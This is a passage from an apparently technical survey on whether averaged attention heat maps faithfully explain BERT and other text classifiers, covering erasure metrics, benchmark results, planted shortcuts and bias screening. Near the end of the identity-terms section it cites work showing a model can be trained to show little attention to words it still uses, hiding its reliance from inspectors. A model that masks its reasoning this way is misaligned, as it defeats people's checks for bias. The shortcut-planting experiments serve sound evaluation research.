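Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out a gap in the argument. A head cannot produce every possible set of weights, because it has to compute them from queries and keys. If the keys have length 64, the table of matching scores has a rank of at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of its rows can be combined to give all the others. They trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 random alternative sets of weights for each. Every alternative required a rank above 64, so the head could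 not have produced it. This shows that suitable alternatives are rarer than Brunner and colleagues' argument implies, but random attempts cannot rule them out.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest shorter keys, which restrict the possible weights further, or longer value vectors, which remove the free dimensions. Neither change generally reduced accuracy on ten text classification datasets. With the usual value vectors, the IMDB classifier classified 88.4% of reviews correctly with keys of length 1 and 80.3% with keys of length 64. The models were small and trained from scratch, so the result may not hold for BERT.

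### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues also proposed the method that Sun and Marasović used to remove weight with no effect on a head's output. Let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all changes with $\tilde{a}V = 0$. Effective attention is then

$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{j=1}^{k}(a\cdot u_j)\,u_j .$$

The head's output stays the same, since $a^{\perp}V = aV$. But the entries of $a^{\perp}$ can be negative or greater than 1 and need not sum to 1, so they are no longer shares of a total. Sun and Marasović describe how to find the vectors $u_j$ with a singular value decomposition of $V$. Repeating the decomposition for all 144 heads makes effective attention slower to compute than ordinary weights.

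They compared ordinary and effective attention in BERT-base on five tasks, using a neural network to sort attention matrices by their visual pattern. On four tasks with pairs of sentences, 28% to 36% of the ordinary matrices had mainly vertical stripes, which appear when all positions attend to the same few tokens, often [SEP]. With effective attention, the share fell to 5% to 14%, and more of the matrices showed blocks of attention within a sentence. [SEP] lost weight but [CLS] did not, although Brunner and colleagues had expected both to lose it.

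On SST-2, the sentiment task, vertical stripes fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%, probably because sentences in the SST collection average 19 tokens, far below the 64 at which weights begin to cancel out. Effective attention therefore changes little in a heat map of a short review. In longer reviews, it removes weight that has no effect within a head, but the remaining weight still does not show whether a word supports the decision.

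*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a variant called efficient attention, whose entries always sum to 1. It removes only changes that affect neither the output nor the sum of the weights. Entries can still be negative. For three tokens with one-dimensional values of 2, −1.9 and −0.1, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.84, −0.15 and 0.31. A heat map would need a second colour for the negative weights, although their sign does not indicate the class.

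### Does the answer depend on the task?

The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) concludes that attention may explain some tasks better than others. It cites Vashishth and colleagues, who argue that attention over a single text, as in sentiment classification with a recurrent network, acts like a gate that makes each vector larger or smaller, so the weights need not reflect a comparison between parts of the input. The argument does not apply to self-attention, as used in BERT, where every position compares its query with the keys of the others.

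Attention weights also seem harder to change without changing the decision when a task involves two texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling the weights considerably affected question answering about news articles. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and inference between sentences, but the method did not produce different attention weights. A question restricts which words can be relevant, whereas a film review may praise the film in every sentence. This makes sentiment classification, the most common setting for heat maps, one of the harder cases for using attention as an explanation.

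The survey also separates explanations of single decisions from explanations of a model's general behaviour. Clark and colleagues' finding that some BERT heads link verbs to their objects is the second kind of explanation. It helps explain how BERT represents grammar, but not why it labelled a particular review positive.

Transformers have been studied less than recurrent networks. In Bibal and colleagues' table, nine of the 22 studies with a named model include a transformer, and they call for more work on the differences between single-head and multi-head attention. Kovaleva and colleagues' experiment on BERT is one of the closest counterparts to the test with equal weights, but it changed only one head or one layer at a time. The other layers and the residual connections could make up for the loss, so small effects do not show that the attention weights as a whole are dispensable.

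Averaging over heads can also hide changes in the weights that affect the output. In the running example, swapping the weights of the two heads changes the output but not the average. Models with a single set of weights do not have this problem, though any attention map can show changes in the weights that do not affect the output.

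## How do averaged attention scores compare with other methods in tests?

Averaged attention may explain decisions as well as the alternatives do, even if it has flaws. To test this, researchers apply several methods to the same classifier and texts, then score the explanations. Some scores measure how the output changes when the highest-ranked words are removed, and others measure agreement with human rationales. A method can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other.

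### How the tests score an explanation

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as DeYoung and colleagues define them, are erasure tests and so are meant to measure faithfulness. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_c(x) - f_c(r \text{ alone}) .$$

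A good explanation has high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency, since sufficiency here is the probability lost when only the top words remain. Both measures depend on a cut-off for how many words $r$ includes. DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. Other studies use other cut-offs, so their values are not directly comparable.

The example of the one-layer classifier reading "not a dull film" shows how much the cut-off matters. Averaged attention ranks "dull" first and "not" second, but "not" actually contributes the most. The table uses the classifier's output (0.50 for the full text) instead of a probability.

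| Top-ranked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" (averaged attention) | −0.51 | 0.98 |
| "not" (contributions) | 0.90 | −0.77 |
| "dull" and "not" (either ranking) | 0.50 | −0.09 |

Averaged attention fails both tests when $r$ contains one word, but does exactly as well as the correct ranking when $r$ contains two, because the tests ignore the order and signs of the words within $r$.

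The other two measures compare the scores with human rationales, so they measure plausibility. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses the full ranking, without a cut-off. At each word in the ranked list, precision is the share of the words so far that annotators marked, and recall is the share of all marked words found so far. The area under the curve is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. For a random ranking, it is roughly the share of all words that annotators marked. Token F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ at a chosen cut-off into $2PR/(P+R)$.

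If annotators marked "not" and "dull" as the reason for the positive label, averaged attention would get a perfect AUPRC of 1, and a perfect F1 with a cut-off of two words, even though the word it scores highest counts against the classifier's decision.

DeYoung and colleagues found a similar split in real classifiers. They tested an LSTM with a single attention step on top. For most datasets, BERT supplied the LSTM's word vectors. The table gives the results for film reviews.

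| | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention had the highest AUPRC against the rationales on five of the seven datasets, but lower comprehensiveness than both gradients and LIME on all seven. Researchers still use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026).

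### BERT and DistilBERT on seven datasets

Mylonas and colleagues made the broadest comparison of averaged transformer attention with other methods. They fine-tuned BERT and the smaller DistilBERT on seven datasets: two of hate speech, two of biomedical text, and one each of film reviews, short texts labelled for style and emotion, and sentence pairs. For their plain average, they averaged attention over all heads and layers, then took the [CLS] row.

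They measured faithfulness with a metric of their own, which replaces one token at a time and runs the classifier again. For a text of $S$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{v_i}{r_i} ,$$

where $r_i$ is the token's rank by the absolute value of its score. If the score is positive, $v_i$ is the fall in the class probability when the token is gone. If it is negative, $v_i$ is the rise, and if it is zero, any change counts against the explanation. Unlike comprehensiveness, this metric penalises a wrong sign. In the one-layer example, with deletion instead of replacement, averaged attention would get −0.02 and the signed contributions would get 0.28.

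The next table gives mean ranks among ten methods, where 1 is best. The ten also include a variant that chooses a combination separately for each label and four versions that use matching scores from before the softmax, none of which are shown.

| | Faithfulness, BERT | Faithfulness, DistilBERT | AUPRC, BERT | AUPRC, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
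| Plain average | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| One combination for all texts | 5.6 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Best combination for each text | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

By mean rank, the plain average was about level with LIME and somewhat behind integrated gradients, but results differed widely between datasets. For BERT on film reviews, the plain average scored 0.132 on the faithfulness metric and LIME 0.011, but on the style dataset LIME led by 0.356 to 0.226.

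Choosing the best of 784 ways to combine the attention matrices for each text seems to help much more, but Mylonas and colleagues made that choice with the same metric they then used to judge the result. The best of that many options will look good on the metric even if all of them are equally faithful and their scores differ only by chance.

The rationales are a partly independent check because the selection did not use them. For BERT, choosing a combination for each text raised AUPRC on four of the five datasets that have rationales. The gain was clear for sentence pairs (0.411 to 0.500) and the style dataset (0.399 to 0.479), but very small for film reviews (0.176 to 0.188) and hate speech (0.366 to 0.369). On abstracts of cancer research, AUPRC fell from 0.554 to 0.511. Choosing one combination on a set of texts and keeping it gave better AUPRC ranks than choosing again for each text,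 probably because averaging over many texts removes some of the chance variation in the metric.

This check still concerns plausibility. A second erasure test that removed words in a different way would have checked faithfulness more directly. Mylonas and colleagues also defend their metric partly by showing that it correlates with AUPRC more closely than an older erasure score does (0.73 against 0.66 on average for BERT). This correlation is weak support, because a good faithfulness metric should diverge from AUPRC when a classifier relies on words that annotators would not mark.

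They also looked at which combination had the highest AUPRC for each text. Averaging the heads did best in 27% of cases, more often than any other way of handling them. If all 14 ways had been equally good, each would have won about 7% of the time. But a single head beat the average in roughly 72% of cases. That figure exaggerates the weakness of averaging, because with 12 single heads, one may come out ahead by luck, and nobody knows in advance which one it will be.

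### What the speed is worth

The plain average is by far the cheapest method. Mylonas and colleagues measured these times per text for BERT on one graphics processor:

| Seconds per text | Hate speech posts | Cancer abstracts, scored by sentence | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.3 | 134.9 | 27.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| Plain average | 0.00004 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
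| Best combination for each text | 3.1 | 5.3 | 132.2 |

Searching for the best combination is slow for long reviews because the faithfulness metric runs the classifier once for every token. LIME was faster on reviews than on short posts only because it used 200 altered copies of each review, compared with 2,000 of each post.

Integrated gradients takes 0.39 seconds per explanation, which is fast enough for someone who wants to understand one decision. Explaining a million posts on a website would take about four and a half days on this processor, compared with 42 seconds for the plain average.

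Mihaila found smaller speed ratios. Last-layer averaged attention explained 19.2 texts per second, compared with about 2.8 for methods that combine attention with gradients or relevance, 1.1 for SHAP, 0.2 for integrated gradients and 0.12 for LIME. These figures probably include the time spent running the classifier, which every method needs to do and which takes up most of the time for averaged attention.

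### Agreement with annotators

In a January 2026 study, Mihaila compared averaged attention with human rationales on three tasks, using BERT-base classifiers: sentiment (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). Besides 13 existing methods, Mihaila tested the small network that turns each head's attention weights into a score, training it on rationales for two of the tasks and testing it on the third. The table shows token F1.

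| | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Averaged attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Small trained network | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

On SST-2, averaged attention did about as well as SHAP and LIME, given margins of error of about 0.03. The network did better on all three tasks, so the heads' separate weights seem to contain information about human rationales that averaging loses.

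Averaged attention's F1 of 0.353 on CoLA doesn't measure how well it ranks words. For the existing methods, Mihaila marked a fixed number of top-ranked words, based on the average length of the rationales. On CoLA this number was 15, more than most of the sentences contain. Averaged attention had a recall of 1.000, so it marked every word in the rationales, and with a precision of 0.214, it probably marked nearly all the other words too.

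The random figure for CoLA is also suspicious, because random marking should not beat marking every word. The precision and recall values suggest that the random figures for CoLA and HateXplain were swapped. If so, averaged attention had a lower F1 than random marking on HateXplain (0.362 against 0.387). It still picked words better than chance, since annotators had marked 54% of the words it chose, compared with about 39% of randomly chosen words. Its F1 was low because it marked only half as many words as the annotators did.

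The trained network could mark any number of words, which helped it. On SST-2 it marked more than twice as many words as the annotators did. Its precision was lower than that of averaged attention (0.285 against 0.364), but its F1 was higher because it found 66% of the words the annotators had marked, compared with 30% for averaged attention. On a ranking measure that needs no cut-off, the network did best on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

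Mihaila prefers annotators' rationales to erasure tests because of the problems with erasure, and considers rationales a sounder standard where people have to understand the explanation. But agreement with annotators still does not measure faithfulness. The network learns to imitate annotators, who do not know how the classifier works, and Mihaila trained it only on texts that BERT had classified correctly. If BERT reached a correct label for a bad reason, training would still reward the network for highlighting the words a person would choose.

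Training can also make attention weights more like human judgments of which words matter. In a study of biased news sentences, Chen and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning for differences between the last layer's [CLS] row and the words that experts had marked. They treat the penalty as a way to change plausibility, and assess faithfulness separately by masking the marked words and then restoring individual heads. The penalty changed classification performance only modestly, raising it for some models and slightly lowering it for others. When they compared last-layer attention, rollout and gradient-weighted attention with the experts' marks, no method was consistently best across versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

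### Attention alone, attention with gradients, and SHAP

Eggen and colleagues ran erasure tests on BERT classifiers for film reviews, sentences about films, and news topics. They derive one of their methods from Shapley values, but it ranks words exactly as the plain average over heads and layers does. Another multiplies each weight in the [CLS] rows by its gradient, if the gradient is positive, before averaging. The table lists comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

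| | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |
| Attention alone | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.087 / 0.208 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |

Averaged attention is clearly better than random scores on every dataset. In comprehensiveness, its gain over random scores is 43% of SHAP's gain on SST-2, 47% on AG News and 68% on IMDB. Attention combined with gradients matches SHAP on SST-2 and scores higher than SHAP in comprehensiveness on IMDB. The combined method needs one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many runs of the classifier.

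These results agree with the faithfulness violation test, in which gradients also improved raw attention. The comparison is unusually well controlled because every method is tested with the same classifiers, texts and masking. It may favour SHAP, though, because SHAP also calculates its scores by hiding words and observing the output.

Scores from the [CLS] row generally did better than scores from other parts of the attention matrix. Scores based on the attention between ordinary words had lower comprehensiveness on all three datasets (0.098 on SST-2, for example). Grad-SAM, which uses every row, reached 0.152 on SST-2, compared with 0.227 for the gradient-weighted [CLS] row alone.

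Eggen and colleagues also report an F1 score, but they calculate it without rationales. They keep the top 20% of the tokens, mask the rest, and compare the new predictions with the original ones. Averaged attention scored 0.735 on SST-2, 0.752 on IMDB and 0.897 on AG News. The AG News score is less impressive than it looks, because keeping a random 20% of the tokens gave 0.746. A news article contains so many words about its topic that the classifier often needs only a few of them.

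### What can go wrong in an erasure test

Deleting a word leaves a text unlike those the classifier learned from, and it also moves the word's neighbours together. Mylonas and colleagues show this second effect in a sentence containing "metric", "is" and "amazing". The attention from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07 in the original sentence and 0.12 after they deleted "is", but only 0.08 when they replaced "is" with the token for unknown words.

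Test results also depend on which token replaces a word. Eggen and colleagues use BERT's mask token, but Mylonas and colleagues avoid it because BERT was originally trained to fill in masked words from the context. If the mask token hides "superb" in "a superb, brilliant film", BERT may infer that a word of praise is missing, which would make "superb" look less important than it was. BERT wasn't trained to fill in the token for unknown words, but that token rarely occurs in its normal input, so using it may distort the results in a different way.

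A gentler approach is to erase only part of each word. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) sets randomly chosen entries of each word's embedding to zero, removing more entries from words with higher scores. To measure comprehensiveness for "not a dull film", the method would remove about 54% of the entries for "dull" and 23% of those for "not". *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) adopts the method to keep the altered inputs closer to real ones. Unlike ordinary comprehensiveness, the method uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so rescaling the scores changes the result. If the scores were divided by their maximum, "dull" would lose all its entries.

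In a text with redundant evidence, a correct explanation can get a poor score because removing its top-ranked word changes little. Mihaila points out that other paths through the network can also make up for the removed word.

The metrics can contradict one another. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) gives an example from a sentiment classifier in which LIME ranks last of four methods on sufficiency but first on another metric, the share of tokens that must be removed before the decision changes. Of the six metrics in that study, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were the best at distinguishing good explanations from bad ones, and they took less computation. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which popular metrics correlated only weakly, and they recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

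### Masking words and retraining

Retraining the model on masked texts removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, mask the top-ranked 10% of the tokens in every text and train a new model on the result. They then recalculate the scores with the new model, mask another 10%, and repeat until every token is masked. If the scores are faithful, performance should fall faster than it does with random masking.

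Recalculating the scores at each step deals with much of the redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful method may rank only "great" highly, and a model trained without "great" can still learn from "liked". Once "great" is masked, however, the new scores should rank "liked" highly, so the next step masks it too.

The results below are for an LSTM with one attention step. A score of 100 would mean that the first masking step removed everything useful, and a score of 0 or less means the method did no better than random masking.

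| | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Diabetes records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anemia records | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |

Attention had the highest score on three of these five datasets and on two of three artificial question-answering tasks, so it can be among the more faithful methods for an LSTM. However, the ranking depends heavily on the task. Integrated gradients scored more than twice as high as attention on SST, while attention scored almost six times as high as integrated gradients on the diabetes records.

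Madsen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, but only with the gradient methods. They left out attention because there is no agreed way to turn the weights of a transformer's many heads into word scores. The good results for attention therefore do not cover averaged heads.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) objects that the retraining test doesn't examine the classifier people use, because every step trains a new one. The results apply to a type of model on a dataset, so they cannot show whether a particular heat map is faithful.

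Masking can also reveal the correct label. Madsen and colleagues calculate the gradient scores for that label, so a gradient method may rank "bad" highly in negative reviews but not in positive ones. After masking, "bad" remains only in positive reviews, and the new model can learn to treat it as a sign of praise. Performance then rises, which makes the method look less faithful than it is. Attention weights do not depend on a chosen label, so this may affect them less, which could explain part of their lead over the gradient methods.

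### Why the studies disagree

These studies tested different kinds of attention scores, so a good result for one kind is weak evidence about the others. DeYoung et al. and Madsen et al. tested a single row of weights that directly feeds the class scores. Mihaila averaged 12 rows from BERT's last layer, while Mylonas et al. and Eggen et al. averaged all 144 attention matrices.

Results for the rival methods also vary between tests. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of DeYoung and colleagues' seven datasets but scored slightly below the plain average in Mylonas and colleagues' faithfulness test. The film reviews in that test averaged 388 tokens, and LIME estimated a coefficient for each word from only 200 altered copies. With fewer copies than tokens, its scores were probably very noisy. More copies would have improved LIME's results but made it even slower.

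## Can a heat map reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong words?

People often use heat maps to look for shortcuts, which are words or patterns that predict the label in the training data but have little to do with the task. The message headers in the newsgroup posts that Ribeiro and colleagues studied were shortcuts. Identity terms such as "Muslim" are shortcuts in a hate-speech classifier. Ratings such as "3 out of 10" are shortcuts in film reviews, and can lead BERT to ignore most of the review. A classifier that uses a shortcut may do well on test data from the same source and fail on other data.

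A heat map can mislead by giving a false alarm, where a dark word hardly affects the decision, or a miss, where the decision depends on a pale word. Suppose most positive reviews in a training set come from a website whose writers say "film", and most negative ones from a site whose writers say "movie". A classifier might then label "not a dull film" positive because of "film" alone. With the averaged attention scores from the running example, "dull" would have 0.538 and "film" only 0.154, so readers would have little reason to suspect "film". Misses are worse than false alarms, because a follow-up test takes some time but will usually expose a false alarm, whereas nothing prompts readers to test a pale word.

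### Planting a word that decides the label

Nobody has a full list of a real classifier's shortcuts, so researchers plant one and check whether the scores highlight it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, only the articles could help a classifier predict them. Their bidirectional LSTM with one attention step labelled more than 97% of the test reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles.

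Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so a heat map would have missed the shortcut almost completely. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. When that was the second half, its articles received 12.0% of the attention on average and the irrelevant articles in the first half received about 12.6%, so a reader would have overlooked the relevant articles and mistaken irrelevant ones for important.

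The results also varied between training runs. When the decisive articles were in the first half, nearly all of one model's attention to articles went to them, and they stood out clearly. But that share averaged only 15.9% over 11 runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every model was more than 97% accurate. Someone who had trained only one model might have concluded that attention reliably reveals shortcuts.

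An LSTM can carry information about an article to other positions, which may explain why attention went elsewhere, but a reader still sees the wrong word coloured. The experiment did not average attention over heads, so it does not directly measure how well a BERT heat map would do.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used BERT as well as an LSTM, but did not test attention. They added invented tokens to film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest design, one token determined the label. In the others, either the token counted only if a second special token was present, or the order of two tokens determined the label. BERT was at least 99.7% accurate on texts with these shortcuts, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so BERT must have relied on the added tokens.

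The table gives precision for BERT on SST-2, meaning the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. This share is based on the top token for the first shortcut and the top two for the others.

| | One token | Token in context | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
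| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The length of the gradient has no sign, so it can identify shortcuts without showing which class they favour. With the LSTM, the precision of gradient length fell to about 0.5 for the two-token shortcuts, while gradient × input reached 0.76 and 0.92. A method that works for one architecture may fail for another, which is a further reason not to apply Zhou and colleagues' figures to BERT.

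Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested a more realistic shortcut. They placed one actor's name in a few positive film reviews and another's in a few negative ones, altering 0.3% of the training set. They trained GPT-2, a small generative model, as a classifier on this set, then measured its accuracy on the same test reviews with different names in them.

| | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
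|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The names affected the output mainly through a few attention heads in late layers. The most important head gave the planted name more attention than it gave random names, so attention weights can contain evidence that the classifier relies on that name. But averaging over the heads can hide this evidence.

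### Identity terms

Planted words provide a known answer, but real shortcuts may behave differently. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied words for race, gender and religion in hate-speech classifiers. They replaced the words for one group $g$ with those for each other group $g'$ and measured

$$\Big|\,f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big)\Big| ,$$

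where $G$ is the set of groups, $x^{(g')}$ is the altered text and $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the class predicted for the original. A large value means that the prediction depends on which group the text mentions. With three or more groups, opposite changes can cancel in the average, so it's also worth looking at each swap separately.

They then tested whether 16 variants of explanation methods gave identity terms higher scores when this value was larger. For BERT, scoring terms by erasing them worked best, and gradient lengths also worked well. Attention did better than gradient methods that average a vector's entries, but was not among the best. Methods that were more faithful on other metrics were not necessarily better at detecting these biased predictions.

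Attention became much less useful after the researchers trained BERT to give identity terms low explanation scores, especially when the training penalised attention to these terms. Erasure and gradient lengths mostly remained useful. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that a model can learn to show little attention to words it still uses. Identity terms that look pale on a heat map are therefore weak evidence that a classifier is fair, especially if its developer has trained it to produce acceptable heat maps.

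Low scores are also a poor way to choose between classifiers. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues found that no explanation method consistently identified the fairest model as well as swapping the identity terms in a validation set did.

### Is attention useful for screening?

Bastings and Filippova argue that developers looking for shortcuts should use input attribution methods, such as gradient × input, instead of attention. These methods directly address which words the classifier used, and they usually follow the whole calculation from the word embeddings to the class score, whereas attention is only one step of it. Researchers also sometimes judge attention by comparing it with gradients, which raises the question of why they don't use the gradients instead. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention may suit other users and goals, and that no list of word scores can fully explain a deep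 network's decision.

The usual reply is that attention weights are fast enough to compute for screening a large collection of texts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, chose BERT's averaged last-layer [CLS] weights partly for this reason. They multiplied each weight by the probability of the predicted class, made the product negative if the prediction was negative, and averaged the results for each word over all texts. The average links a word to positive or negative predictions, which a single heat map cannot do. But a word that occurs mostly in positively classified reviews gets a positive average whether or not it influenced the classifier.

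Some rare words got very high scores by accident, so the researchers subtracted a penalty that shrinks as a word becomes more frequent. They then looked for words that ranked much higher in one kind of review than in another. "Spielberg", for example, might matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews. Finally, they replaced these words with similar words and kept the ones whose replacement changed the classifier's accuracy enough. The table shows how many of the top 50 words after each step were shortcuts, according to human annotators.

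| | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | Kitchen products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| With comparison between datasets | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| With word replacement as well | 32% | 56% | 100% |

For the film-review sentences, attention alone mainly selected words such as "terrific" and "heartfelt", which ought to affect the decision. The later steps were mainly responsible for separating these words from shortcuts. The annotators judged whether a word determined the sentiment of the sample sentences, not whether the classifier had used it, and these figures don't measure what the method missed.

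In one test, a classifier had to distinguish surgeons from physicians using biographies in which occupation was strongly linked to gender. Nine of 12 gendered words ranked among the top 50 by averaged attention. The scores may have missed the other three, or the classifier may not have used them.

Integrated gradients did about as well as attention in the first step. After all three steps, shortcuts made up 34% of its top 50 words for film-review sentences and 60% for Yelp, compared with 32% and 56% for attention.

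Speed is a good reason to prefer attention to erasure, but a weaker reason to prefer it to gradients. On BERT, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds per text for attention, 0.026 for gradients and 0.330 for erasure. At those rates, a million posts would take about seven hours with attention or gradients and almost four days with erasure. They processed one text at a time, so the ratios may differ for large batches. In Mihaila's timings, however, averaged attention was clearly faster.

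*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) offers a compromise between a plain average and many erasures. It uses erasure tests to learn how to combine the weights of different heads. For text that language models generate, this method performs about as well as methods that need many erasures, with much less computation.

### Checking one suspected word

Whichever method raises the suspicion, the next task is to test the word's effect. The studies above suggest this procedure:

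1. Mask the word and measure the change in the class probability. A clear change makes a false alarm less likely. No change may mean that the word is unimportant or that other words provide the same evidence.
2. Replace it with a neutral word of the same kind. This tests whether the gap or the mask token caused the change. Eshuijs and colleagues compared planted names with random names of the same gender and number of tokens.
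3. Mask and replace random words of similar frequency. If these changes have equally large effects, the suspected word is not special. Matching frequency matters because BERT tends to give rarer words longer vectors.
4. Repeat the test on many texts from every class, including texts in which the suspected word conflicts with the other evidence. This rules out a coincidence in one text and shows whether the word can reverse decisions.
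5. Retrain the classifier with several random seeds. If the effect disappears in most runs, it probably belongs to one particular model. That model still needs fixing if people use it, but the training data do not make the shortcut inevitable.
6. Compare the heat map with a second attribution method. Agreement makes it less likely that the suspicion came from a quirk of attention. For BERT, the length of the gradient is a sensible choice, given its results with planted tokens.

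Suppose masking "film" lowers the predicted probability of a positive label by 0.20 on average, and replacing it with "movie" lowers it by 0.18. If the same changes to random words lower it by 0.02, the classifier very probably uses "film" as a shortcut. If they lower it by 0.17, the test mainly shows that the classifier is sensitive to damaged text.

Attribution methods can disagree about the same word. In one sentence, Bastings and colleagues found that "eastwood" got the highest score from gradient length, the lowest from LIME and a middling one from integrated gradients. When methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that the methods explain the same output and score the same units, then comparing their baselines and approximation errors. Averaged attention does not explain a particular class score, so it may disagree with LIME simply because the two measure different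 things.

The procedure starts from a suspected word, so it cannot find words that the classifier relies on but the heat map fails to highlight. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check whether their explanation method highlights it. If the heat map fails to highlight an identity term that this model must use, a pale identity term in the real classifier's heat map is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the term.

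### What to report

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item reporting checklist for methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. Averaged attention does not do this, but the right-hand column applies their items to an averaged-attention heat map.

| Item to report | For averaged attention |
|---|---|
| Model, training data and output | Name the classifier and state that all classes share the same scores |
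| Units and display | Explain how you merged word pieces, treated special tokens and scaled colours |
| Baseline | None |
| Meaning of a word's absence | None for the map; name the mask or replacement in follow-up tests |
| Path or sampling strategy | None; name the heads, layers and part of the matrix instead |
| Mathematical guarantees | The scores sum to 1, not to the class score |
| Approximation and randomness | No sampling error; give the number of training runs and their seeds |
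| Sanity check | Show whether the map changes with random model parameters or training labels |
| Faithfulness or stability | Give at least one measure of each |
| Known failures | Mention missing signs, mixed positions and attention sinks |

The checklist has no separate item for planted shortcuts, but Sarpong and Commey consider tests with them especially useful for text. Many misleading cues in text are single words or fixed phrases, which researchers can insert under controlled conditions.

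## Does the method carry over to large language models?

Many people now classify texts by asking a large language model for a label instead of training BERT on labelled examples. The model generates its answer one token at a time, predicting each token from all the tokens before it. If a user asks whether "not a dull film" is positive or negative, the model answers with a word. The user can still average the attention weights over the heads, but the weights come from a different row of the attention matrix, most of the weight may go to a single meaningless token, and the user may not have access to the weights.

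### Which row to read

BERT is an encoder, but most large language models are decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The softmax for position $i$ therefore covers only positions 1 to $i$.

A large language model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position, so the attention row of the last token before the answer replaces the [CLS] row. As with BERT, this row is the same for every label, because the model compares one final vector with the output vectors of all tokens in its vocabulary, including "Positive" and "Negative".

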